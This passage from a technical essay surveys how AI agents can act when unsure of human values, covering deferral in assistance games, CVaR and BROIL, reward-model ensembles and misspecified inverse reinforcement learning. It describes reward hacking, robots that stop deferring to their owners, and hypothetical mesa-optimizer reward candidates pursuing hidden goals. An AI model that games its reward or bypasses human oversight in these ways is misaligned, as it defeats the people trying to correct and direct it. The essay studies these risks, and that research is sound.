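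The argument doesn't require a posterior. Suppose the robot knows only that v is between 0.45 and 0.7, and that asking lowers utility by c. With p at 0.4, the largest regret is 0.1 for going south and 0.15 for the detour. For deferring it is 0.15e + c, because the worst mistake is to take the detour when v is 0.45. If the owner's error rate e is 20%, deferring minimises the largest regret as long as c is below 0.07. Under the posterior above, the limit is 0.025, so in this example a robot that guards against the worst case will ask more often.

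### When a person can't choose

So far we have assumed that the owner has one utility function and sometimes misjudges it. But people also hesitate because an option is better in one way and worse in another. Developers who collect preference data for language models generally make people choose anyway, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes reasonable people look error-prone.

In their model, the person has two utility functions. When forced to choose, she weights them by w and 1 − w, and w varies a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose she compares two chatbot answers, and the first leads by 2 points on thoroughness while the second leads by 2 on clarity. With weight w on thoroughness, the first answer's overall lead is 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. If w varies around 0.5, she will choose the first answer about half the time. If one answer leads by a point on both counts,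 its overall lead is 1 whatever w is, so she will always choose it.

An algorithm that assumes one utility function will treat her reversals as random error. Both explanations fit a single pair of answers equally well. Distinguishing them takes many pairs, because her reversals are concentrated where the two utilities conflict, while ordinary mistakes are most common where the options are close in value. A robot that is certain of its estimate will not defer to someone it considers error-prone, so here it would ignore a person who hasn't made a mistake.

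Experiments with real goods support part of this account. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose from every menu with people who could put off choosing at a small cost. To be consistent, someone who picks A when B is available shouldn't elsewhere pick B when A is available. Of the 130 people who had to choose, 56% never failed this test, compared with 72% of the 215 who could defer. Some of the difference may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. But a model with incomplete preferences also explained the second group's behaviour better. Gerasimou (2021) finds that models of incomplete preferences best explain 22% of subjects, so incomplete preferences are common but far from universal.

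The simplest remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, but it is harder to settle what the algorithm should do with that answer. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as near-indifference, which places the reward close to b. That fails if the courier's owner has no settled view anywhere between 0.45 and 0.7. The owner would answer "I'm not sure" at both 0.5 and 0.65, and v can't be close to both. The transplant study's "too close to call" option is ambiguous in the same way, because a person might choose it when two outcomes are nearly equal or when each is much better than the other in a different respect.

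Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones by letting people choose among four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers usually discard comparisons that people decline to make. Drago and colleagues keep them as evidence that two objectives conflict, and learn a reward with several components, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car.

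This makes learning harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in extreme cases has a convex loss function, so training can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The designer also has to know how many objectives there are. The model doesn't account for the fact that people may answer "incomparable" because the question was unclear.

Benavoli and colleagues apply the same idea to the assistance game. They give each option a list (vector) of utilities instead of a single number, and the robot compares its three actions only by dominance. If the person makes no mistakes, neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain, another action always dominates deferring, as before. They conclude that allowing options to be incomparable restores their original results.

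But an option can be undominated without being the best. Suppose the courier's owner has two utility functions, one with v = 0.45 and one with v = 0.7, and the robot knows both exactly. With p at 0.4, the detour is worth 0.45 under the first and 0.7 under the second, while south is worth 0.6 under both. If south is the current plan, deferring leads to south, because the owner in the game approves a new option only if it is better than the current plan. Neither deferring nor taking the detour without asking is dominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position remains undecided and takes no action. That policy is sensible, but it doesn't follow from dominance, so the designer has to add it.

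### Whether anyone can answer

Deferral depends on a person who is available and willing to answer in time. An owner who replies after the robot has driven halfway along the north road can't save much. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says that, for software agents, deferring recovers the most before the agent commits itself, and less as side effects accumulate. Waiting to defer may show whether the agent needs help at all, but it also risks an action that nobody can undo.

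Asking also takes up the person's attention. Benavoli and colleagues find that if messages carry any penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages. This would keep the robot asking, but the interruptions would still take up the person's time. Their formula also sets the penalty as a fraction of the size of the current arrangement's utility, so the penalty changes with the arbitrary choice of zero on the utility scale, and there is no penalty when the current arrangement has a utility of 0.

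*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) proposes letting people set a budget for a household assistant's questions, postpone them, or name times when it shouldn't interrupt. It also suggests matching the response to the source of the uncertainty. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant can wait for a better reading. If it knows a person's general preference but not what she is doing now, it can ask about that. The assistant could also recognise when ambiguity persists after plenty of observation. For a reward learner, this might mean that the person's values have a gap and that it should stop asking.

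A person who knows her own values may still choose the wrong action, because the choice also depends on her beliefs about the world. Suppose the robot has good evidence that the probability p that the north road is open is 0.4, but the owner thinks it is almost certainly open. If the robot lets her choose the route, she picks north, which has an expected value of 0.4, when going south would have given 0.6. If the robot asks only how bad a late delivery would be, she can answer from her own values, which she knows best, and the robot can combine her answer with its evidence about the roads. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes clarification, where the agent keeps control and asks for information, from deferral. When the robot knows more about the world and the person knows more about her values, clarification makes better use of what each knows.

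Deferral has the opposite advantage when the owner has seen something the robot hasn't, such as a police cordon on the south road. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may fail when the person and the robot hold different beliefs, and leave the problem for later work. Their proofs also assume that both share a prior over the person's possible utility functions, which an earlier version of the work, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), concedes is unlikely in practice.

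A sole owner has nothing to gain by misleading a robot that is trying to maximise their utility, but two owners who share a robot could each gain by claiming to care more than they do. If Ana mildly prefers punctual deliveries and Ben mildly prefers the robot to save its battery, a robot that averaged their reports would favour whoever exaggerated most.

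## Between the average candidate and the worst

A robot often has to act when it can't ask anyone more questions. If it averages the candidate reward functions, it behaves as if it were certain that their mean is the true reward function. Under maximin, a very improbable candidate can determine which policy it chooses. Several methods between these two start from a posterior over the candidates, then give extra weight to those under which a policy does badly.

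Suppose feedback has left three candidates, and the robot has to choose between two policies:

| Policy | Candidate 1 (50%) | Candidate 2 (40%) | Candidate 3 (10%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | −20 | 6.2 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.4 |

Averaging selects X and maximin selects Y. Maximin would still select Y if candidate 3 had a probability of one in a million.

### The mean of the worst tail

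Investors face a similar choice between a portfolio with a high average return and one that rarely loses much. One measure they use is 90% value at risk, the return that a portfolio has a 90% chance of at least reaching. That figure is 8 for policy X and 5 for policy Y, so value at risk favours X. Both figures would be the same if the −20 were −2,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the lower tail of the distribution. Over the worst 10%, it is −20 for X and 4 for Y. The worst 20% contains all of candidate 3's probability and a quarter of candidate 2's, so X scores (0.1 × −20 + 0.1 × 8) / 0.2 = −6, and Y scores 4.5. When the tail covers the whole distribution, CVaR is the ordinary mean. X overtakes Y once the tail covers more than 80% of the probability.

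Unlike maximin, CVaR depends on how probable the bad candidate is. If candidate 3 had a probability of 1% and candidate 2 had 49%, the worst 10% would average 5.2 for X and 4.9 for Y, so X would win on CVaR alone.

### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two measures. Their method, BROIL, picks the policy that maximises

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

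where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With a 10% tail, X scores 6.2λ − 20(1 − λ) and Y scores 5.4λ + 4(1 − λ). X wins only if λ is above 24/24.8, or about 0.97.

To compute the best policy, BROIL uses another formula for CVaR. Let t be the share of the probability in the tail, pᵢ the probability of candidate i, and Jᵢ the policy's expected return under it. CVaR is then

max over σ of [σ − (1/t) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − Jᵢ)]

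Here σ is a trial cut-off for the tail, and the sum is the average shortfall below it. For X with t = 0.2, a cut-off of 10 gives 10 − 5 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 30) = −9, and a cut-off of 8 gives 8 − 5 × (0.1 × 28) = −6. No other cut-off gives a higher value, so CVaR is −6, as before.

The computer can choose the policy and the cut-off together. As in Regan and Boutilier's method, it represents the policy by its occupancy measure d, which makes each Jᵢ linear. It also gives each candidate a shortfall variable zᵢ and solves this linear program:

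- Maximise λ Σ pᵢJᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − (1/t) Σ pᵢzᵢ].
- Require zᵢ ≥ σ − Jᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every candidate.
- Require that some policy could produce d.

Shortfalls reduce the objective, so the solution makes each zᵢ as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, σ − Jᵢ). Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state.

Each extra candidate adds only one variable and two constraints, so the program can handle thousands of reward functions sampled from a posterior. Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. That time excludes producing the posterior, which usually requires solving a planning problem for every sample.

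BROIL can also score a policy by its return minus the demonstrator's return under the same candidate, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret. Like ordinary regret, this score doesn't depend on where each candidate's zero is set, but it does depend on each candidate's unit. They scale every sampled set of reward weights to length 1, but a unit may still matter more to the person under one candidate than under another.

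### Maximin over a class of posteriors

In robust Bayesian terms, CVaR is also the lowest expected return an opponent can force by reweighting the posterior, if the opponent can't multiply any candidate's probability by more than 1/t. The opponent puts as much weight as possible on the worst candidate, then on the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. For X with t = 0.2, the limit on candidate 3 is 0.5. The other half goes to candidate 2, so the expected return is 0.5 × −20 + 0.5 × 8 = −6, which matches the CVaR. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes a related game, in which an adversary perturbs the distribution of a policy's returns.

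The full BROIL objective is the lowest expected return over every set of weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy

λpᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ [λ + (1 − λ)/t] pᵢ

BROIL is therefore maximin over a class of posteriors, the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised, with candidate reward functions in place of states of the world. If the tail is no wider than the probability of the least likely candidate, the upper limits have no effect and the class is Berger and Berliner's ε-contamination class with ε = 1 − λ. This holds for X and Y with a 10% tail, so the threshold of 0.97 means that X is the robust choice only if the possible error in the posterior is below about 3%.

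Brown and colleagues base the settings on the user's tolerance for risk. They suggest that a self-driving car should be cautious when it meets an unknown object, while a robot vacuum needs less caution on an unfamiliar floor pattern. But if the returns are utilities, they already reflect how much the person minds a crash, so adding extra aversion to low returns counts that dislike twice. Doubt about the posterior seems a better reason to use CVaR, and the settings should then reflect how wrong the posterior's probabilities might be.

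As a form of maximin, BROIL can also lead an agent to abandon its own plans.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a factory's machines pass through four states as they age, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior in which doing nothing costs little on average but has a growing risk of very high costs as a machine ages. The policy with the best mean return never replaced parts. The policy with the best CVaR over the worst 1% always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the middle two. Intermediate values of λ improved CVaR substantially with a small loss in mean return.

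In the second experiment, a robot crossed a grid of white and red cells after seeing one demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration suggested that red was worse, but not by how much. With 2,000 posterior samples, averaging led the robot to take a short cut through red. Maximising the CVaR of baseline regret over the worst 5% led it to avoid red completely. Maximising the CVaR of return led it to cross one red cell, because some candidates penalised white cells too and a long detour would have added up to a large penalty.

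BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than both an earlier maximin method and a method that imitates the demonstrator's overall behaviour. But the researchers scored every method using the posterior BROIL had optimised against, so BROIL was bound to do well. The comparison doesn't test whether the posterior was any good.

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the recorded behaviour under every candidate, finds which candidates are in the tail, and adjusts the policy slightly. The adjustment weights candidates outside the tail by the lower limit in the formula above and those inside by the upper limit. The robot needs no extra practice for additional candidates,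 because the same recording can be scored under all of them.

In two of the tests, a simulated robot collected trash while avoiding a border, and a simulated arm reached for a target near a region of unknown value. The table compares PG-BROIL with a method that learned from the same human preferences but optimised the posterior mean:

| Average per episode | PG-BROIL | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
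| Pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Steps in the border | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Arm's steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Arm's steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 |

In the trash task, the mean reward for being inside the white area was about as high as for collecting trash, so a robot that optimized the mean had little reason to collect any. Many candidates gave the white area a negative value. A robot that also had to do well under those candidates couldn't rely on staying there, so it collected trash. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, while no other method's margin exceeded 1.7.

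The results for the trash and Boxing tasks are for the best λ, which favors PG-BROIL, and those for the arm and Boxing tasks come from only three training runs each. Training was also unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, even though λ = 0 optimizes only CVaR.

In the trash task, a method that applies CVaR to outcomes under a single learned reward function collected only 1.1 pieces. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reviews several methods of this kind, which maximise the average reward of the worst few per cent of outcomes. They can make rare failures rarer, but only if the reward function assigns those failures low reward.

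### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models rarely have a full posterior over reward functions. Instead, they often train an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on similar feedback, and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score by exploiting a reward model's errors.

There are three common ways to turn an ensemble's scores for a response into one reward: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

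−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This formula gives the worst case over all distributions of rewards, where each distribution is scored by its expected reward plus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the posterior, a measure of how far it is from the posterior. CVaR limits how much any probability can be raised, whereas this formula penalizes changes. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the posterior is normal, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

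Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and the other two at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64. With β = 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives 0.6 − 0.64/0.2 = −2.6, below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because ensembles usually have between three and ten members, too few to estimate the distribution's shape well. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

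These rules apply pessimism to each response separately, while BROIL applies it to a whole policy. Suppose a policy answers two equally common questions, and one reward model scores its answers 1 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 1. The policy averages 0.5 under either model, but the minimum score for each answer is 0. A policy whose answers all score 0.4 under both models would therefore rank higher under these rules, even though its average is lower under both models. Dynamic programming overstates regret for the same reason.

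The larger difficulty is that reward models make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that if J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. In one of the paper's audits, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5.

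They also prove that disagreement can't reveal an error shared by every model. If all the models overrate a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the response were that good. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or an exact check of the answer.

Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. With five reward models, choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time and choosing by the minimum 10.8%, a difference of one problem. No rule was reliably better than the mean. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the generated answers were correct, so the differences might be larger if a stronger model wrote the answers.

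Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for training. As an ensemble grows, the performance of a policy trained on its mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the same process could have produced. Independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but shared errors remain. Ensembles that save compute may be especially prone to shared errors, such as those in *UMM-RM* (2025), whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers.

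### Pessimistic training

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds the caution into a single reward model. The method starts with an ordinary reward model, then retrains it to give a low score, relative to a reference policy, to whichever policy currently scores highest. A penalty for mispredicting the human comparisons stops the model from becoming arbitrarily pessimistic. In effect, training searches for the reward function that rates the policy lowest while still fitting the feedback. Scoring relative to a reference policy makes sense because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

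Developers usually control reward hacking with a KL penalty, which keeps the new policy close to the model they started from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most popular safeguard in 2026, and notes that alternatives tend to appear and then vanish. Xu and colleagues trained policies to summarise posts with and without it, and an AI judge compared the results with human summaries:

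| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model made the penalty unnecessary, which is impressive given how badly the ordinary model did without it. But the two models' best results are almost identical. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true reward function.

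*Pessimism's Paradox*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that caution can backfire. The researchers trained three policies to stay close to a reference model, with varying strictness, then trained each further against an ensemble. The strictest policy had the most reward hacking by their measure, at 145.8 against 43.0 and 31.1 for the other two. The evidence is weak because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the proposed cause, a loss of variety in the stricter policies' responses, barely showed up in the measurements. The study also tests staying close to a reference model, which is different from guarding against bad candidates.

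Another line of work guards against changes in the data. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst training error over all distributions of preferences within a set distance of the observed one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does the same for prompts, and *TPO* (2026) covers shifts in prompts, preferences and groups of people together. All three papers report better results when the data shift.

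The class of probabilities in these methods describes who will be asking and what they will prefer, not which reward function is correct for a given person. The methods protect against high error in predicting choices, so a group whose choices are hard to predict may get more attention than a group that a bad answer would harm more.

### Armstrong's case for averaging

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong argues that averaging is better than taking a minimum, provided the average includes everything we know about trade-offs. He imagines an AI that knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. Some variables may be valuable in proportion to their amount, others may be necessary for anything else to have value, and others may be disastrous if they fall below zero.

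Armstrong averages over all possibilities. The result is already cautious, because possible disasters carry a penalty that grows exponentially. But if only a few of a huge number of variables are necessary, losing any one variable reduces the expected value by only a small share. Taking the minimum instead treats every variable as if it were certainly necessary.

His strongest objection is that maximin can require unlimited sacrifice. Suppose there are a million equally probable candidates, each with its own safeguard. Under each candidate, utility equals prosperity if that candidate's safeguard works and zero otherwise. One safeguard is broken, and the AI can cut prosperity from 1,000,000 to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing it. Doing so raises the worst-case expected utility from zero to one billionth, so an AI following maximin would make the trade.

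Armstrong claims more broadly that any good reason for taking a minimum is knowledge that could improve the average instead, though he says he hasn't fully proved this. If we fear that averaging will cause a problem, we can ask how bad the problem would be and what we would give up to avoid it.

Hahami and colleagues' formula gives this some support, because it ranks responses exactly as the average of −exp(−r/β) does. One kind of worst-case reasoning is therefore equivalent to averaging on a curved scale. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tried a similar curve for combining several objectives in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They point out that with dozens of objectives, strict maximin would usually lead to inaction, because almost any action looks harmful by at least one of them.

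The objection is much weaker against BROIL. With a 10% tail, the candidate with the broken safeguard can get a weight of at most ten times its probability, which is one in a million, so BROIL rejects the trade. If that candidate had a probability of 10%, CVaR alone would accept the trade, but putting any substantial weight on the mean would limit how much could be traded away. With λ = 0.5, BROIL gives up at most 1.2 units of average return under the other candidates for each unit it gains under this one.

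### How far to trust the posterior

A commenter on Armstrong's post replies that averaging fails against an opponent. If an enemy has placed landmines where we are most likely to drive, and we can't predict the enemy's choices, we should plan for the worst distribution of mines. This is a good argument about landmines, but it doesn't apply to human values in the same way, because people don't choose their values to defeat a robot.

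Training can still act like an opponent, because a search for high scores finds responses that the reward model overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a generator picks the best-scoring of K responses, the expected overstatement can be as large as √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the errors. With v = 1, the limit is 2.6 for 32 responses and 3.7 for a thousand. But searching hard is a reason for caution only if the posterior is wrong, because the expected return under a correct posterior would be right on average even for the policy that the search selects.

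There are good reasons to think the posterior over reward functions is often unreliable. If feedback can't distinguish two candidates, their relative probabilities stay at their prior values however much data arrives. The posterior also depends on the assumed model of human error, and an ensemble of five reward models gives only a crude estimate of it. Brown and colleagues refer readers without a good prior to Berger's overview of robust Bayesian analysis.

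Armstrong answers that moderate errors in his numbers matter little, because they only rescale parts of the utility. But a moderate error can change the choice between X and Y. If the probability of candidate 3 rose from 10% to 13%, with the other two keeping their proportions, Y would have the higher mean, and few designers could defend one of those figures over the other. Armstrong also concedes that people may be so bad at stating trade-offs that using a minimum is safer in practice.

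CVaR is computed from the same posterior that its defenders distrust, and a 10% tail corrects for errors in its probabilities only up to a factor of ten. If the posterior gives candidate 3 a probability of 0.1% when the evidence supports 20%, the worst 10% averages 7.7 for X and 5.0 for Y. Even CVaR alone then selects X, although Y is better on average at the correct probabilities. A larger ensemble or a stricter rule wouldn't help if every reward model made the same mistake about X.

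It therefore seems best to average first, with the trade-offs included, and then calculate how large an error in the posterior would reverse the choice. If the required error is implausibly large, the robot can act on the average. For X and Y, an error of three percentage points would reverse it, so the robot should take Y unless it can ask another question.

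## When the true values lie outside the class

Reweighting the candidates can't help if the person's true reward function isn't among them, and almost every guarantee so far assumes that it is. Lazzati and Metelli bound the true loss by the largest loss across a set of reward functions, which works only if the set includes the true one. Averaging over a posterior relies on the same assumption, because the posterior assigns no probability to anything outside the candidates.

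### Unanimous approval of a disaster

Suppose all the courier robot's candidate reward functions score trips on speed and battery use, and differ only in the weights they give the two features. The owner also cares about pedestrian safety, which no candidate includes. Compared with the usual route, a short cut along a crowded pavement scores +1 for speed, +1 for battery use and −10 for safety. The short cut scores higher than the usual route under every candidate that gives positive weight to speed and battery use. If the owner weights the three features equally, the short cut is worse by 8.

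None of the rules covered so far prevents this. The short cut dominates the usual route, so Walley's and Levi's rules discard the usual route, and maximin, minimax regret and averaging choose the short cut. The robot has no reason to ask the owner either, because no answer it can foresee would change its choice.

Armstrong defends averaging but accepts that it fails when the true values lie outside the class. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system which optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values. If an AI's target depends only on world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make the AI value happiness. A similar failure can occur even if the candidate reward functions include every variable. An agent may trade away a safeguard without which nothing else has value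 if every candidate treats that safeguard as one good among many.

### What we can prove without exact membership

Some guarantees need less than exact membership. Suppose the true utility function u* is a combination of the candidates,

u* = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c

where none of the weights aᵢ is negative and c is any constant. Then if option X is at least as good as option Y under every candidate, X really is at least as good as Y. To prove this, we subtract one expected utility from the other, which cancels the constant:

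E_X(u*) − E_Y(u*) = Σ aᵢ [E_X(uᵢ) − E_Y(uᵢ)]

Every term on the right is zero or more, so the left side is too. If X is strictly better under some candidate with a positive weight, it is strictly better under u*.

One candidate that counts only speed and another that counts only battery use therefore cover every owner who values only those two things, whatever the trade-off between them. They don't cover an owner who dislikes speed, which would require a negative weight, or one who cares about pedestrians. If the agent can choose any lottery over the outcomes, the condition is also necessary. Dubra and colleagues' theorem implies that for any u* that isn't such a combination, or a limit of them, some option is worse than another under u* even though it scores at least as high under every candidate.

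A second result allows for small errors. Suppose that for some candidate u, every policy's true expected return is within e of its expected return under u. If a policy π has a largest regret of B over the class, its true regret is at most B + 2e. To see why, let π* be the policy that is truly best. Its true return is at most J(π*, u) + e, and the true return of π is at least J(π, u) − e. Subtracting gives

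J(π*, u*) − J(π, u*) ≤ J(π*, u) − J(π, u) + 2e ≤ B + 2e

For example, the courier's detour had a largest regret of 0.25 when the owner put v, the utility of a late delivery, between 0.45 and 0.7. If v is really 0.40, every option's expected utility is within 0.05 of its value at v = 0.45, so the detour's regret is at most 0.35. In this case the regret can't exceed 0.30, because reducing v from 0.45 to 0.40 lowers the value of the detour without raising the value of either road.

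The condition is demanding because it has to hold for every policy. The courier's candidate reward functions might be accurate for every trip the owner has seen and still be wrong by 10 about the short cut. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same problem for language models. A reward model can predict preferences well on responses like those people compared, yet fail on the responses a policy produces after training against it. The survey lists objectives robust to this kind of error among the field's most important open problems.

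For policies that stay close to a reference policy, a standard inequality gives a usable limit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to reward models. If h is the size of the error on a response, then for any λ > 0

average error under the new policy ≤ (1/λ) [KL + log E₀ exp(λh)]

where KL is the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and E₀ is an average over the reference policy's responses. Suppose the robot's current policy uses the pavement once in a million trips, and the learned reward is wrong by 10 on those trips and correct on all others. With λ = 1, the last term is only about 0.02, so a new policy with a divergence of 1 has an average error of at most 1.02. That number can serve as e if we measure regret only against other policies that stay equally close.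 In practice, though, the last term depends on rare errors that nobody has seen yet.

### A veto for every veto

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that averaging candidate utility functions doesn't avoid this problem. A weighted average of several slightly wrong utility functions is also slightly wrong, so if it is dangerous to optimise one such function, it is dangerous to optimise the average.

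A commenter replies that the class doesn't have to contain the true values, as long as every plan they would veto is also vetoed by at least one candidate. A robot that carries out only plans no candidate vetoes will then never carry out one that the true values would veto. A single candidate that heavily penalises driving on pavements would block the short cut, even if it was wrong about speed, battery use and exactly how bad pavement driving is.

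If a veto means "worse than the current plan", the first result above is a special case of this argument. When u* is a non-negative combination of the candidates, any plan that is worse under u* must be worse under at least one candidate. The veto condition can also hold when u* isn't such a combination, because it concerns only the available plans.

Demski agrees that formalising the argument would be interesting, but he still worries that averaging can override one candidate's strong objection. Suppose the candidate that penalises pavement driving has 10% of the weight and scores the short cut at −5, while the rest score it at +2. The average is 1.3, so the robot takes the short cut. Demski roughly estimates that the true utility function needs more than half the total weight to be sure of any consideration. Another participant answers that this holds only if utility is roughly linear.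 If the true utility falls steeply when something essential is lost, averaging is less likely to sacrifice it.

The commenter also expects the robot to ask for clarification whenever a plausible candidate rates a plan very poorly. Demski answers that asking more questions eventually stops being worthwhile, and that the available evidence may not distinguish the remaining candidates. The robot will then search for the plan with the best average score. This search tends to favor unfamiliar plans, because there are many more of them and their scores vary more across candidates. Some of those plans will have a very high average score but be terrible under one candidate.

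One alternative he mentions is to multiply the candidates' utilities together, using their weights as exponents, so that it is never worth reducing any of them to zero. But this requires each utility function to have a meaningful zero point, which can't be determined from preferences.

A larger class is more likely to contain the necessary vetoes, but Demski warns that it may also contain hostile candidates. A search through a rich enough set of possible utility functions could turn up a program that pursues goals of its own, which he calls a mesa-optimizer. Such a candidate might fit all the feedback so far and then score new plans to serve those goals. Giving every candidate a veto would make this worse, because one hostile candidate could block every plan except the one it favoured. The danger is speculative and hardly applies to a short list of weights on speed and battery use, but it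 is more plausible when the candidates are large neural networks that nobody can interpret.

Demski is more optimistic about limiting the search itself. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions and picks at random from the best-scoring part, say the top 1%. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one ordinary trip in a million uses a pavement, at most one in 10,000 will do so under the quantiliser, even though no candidate reward function accounts for pedestrians. This protection doesn't depend on the class, but it requires the ordinary actions to be reasonably safe and gives up some of the benefit of searching for the best plan.

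### Wrong models of how people choose

Feedback narrows the class only through a model of how people's choices depend on their values. If the model is wrong, it can exclude the true reward function, and more feedback of the same kind can't restore it. For example, the value that the booking program inferred for Bangkok depended on the β it assumed. If that β is wrong, further answers from the traveller only narrow the range around the wrong value, and the guaranteed regret keeps falling even though the guarantee is false.

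In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate when data are unlimited. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the optimal policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. But if it has to rank all policies correctly, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of the rationality parameter β.

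A wrong β is harmless in their setting because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. But it matters for the traveller because the program had already fixed the values of Amsterdam and Cardiff, so the whole error went into the value of Bangkok.

None of the standard behavioral models used in inverse reinforcement learning is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how actions change the state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the resulting error on a scale from 0, where the learned and true reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. The error can reach about 0.5 however small the mistake in the discount factor.

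Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the person's is 0.91. The program can't distinguish a reward function from a version shaped with 0.9, because both predict the same behaviour. At 0.91, however, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Apart from a constant, they change each policy's return by

(0.9 − 0.91) × [Φ(s₁) + 0.91Φ(s₂) + 0.91²Φ(s₃) + …]

and Φ can be as large as we like, so the leftover terms can swamp the real rewards. Limits on the size of the rewards would also limit Φ. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class might avoid some of these failures, but they point out that the restricted class must still contain the true reward function.

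They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order. But two opposite reward functions can produce almost the same behaviour if the person barely cares which policy she gets, and in that case choosing the wrong one does her little harm.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if we assume nothing about people's mistakes and try to learn those from behaviour too, we can't rule any reward function out of the class. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because "she pursues R fairly well" is about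 as simple as "she pursues −R and gets everything backwards".

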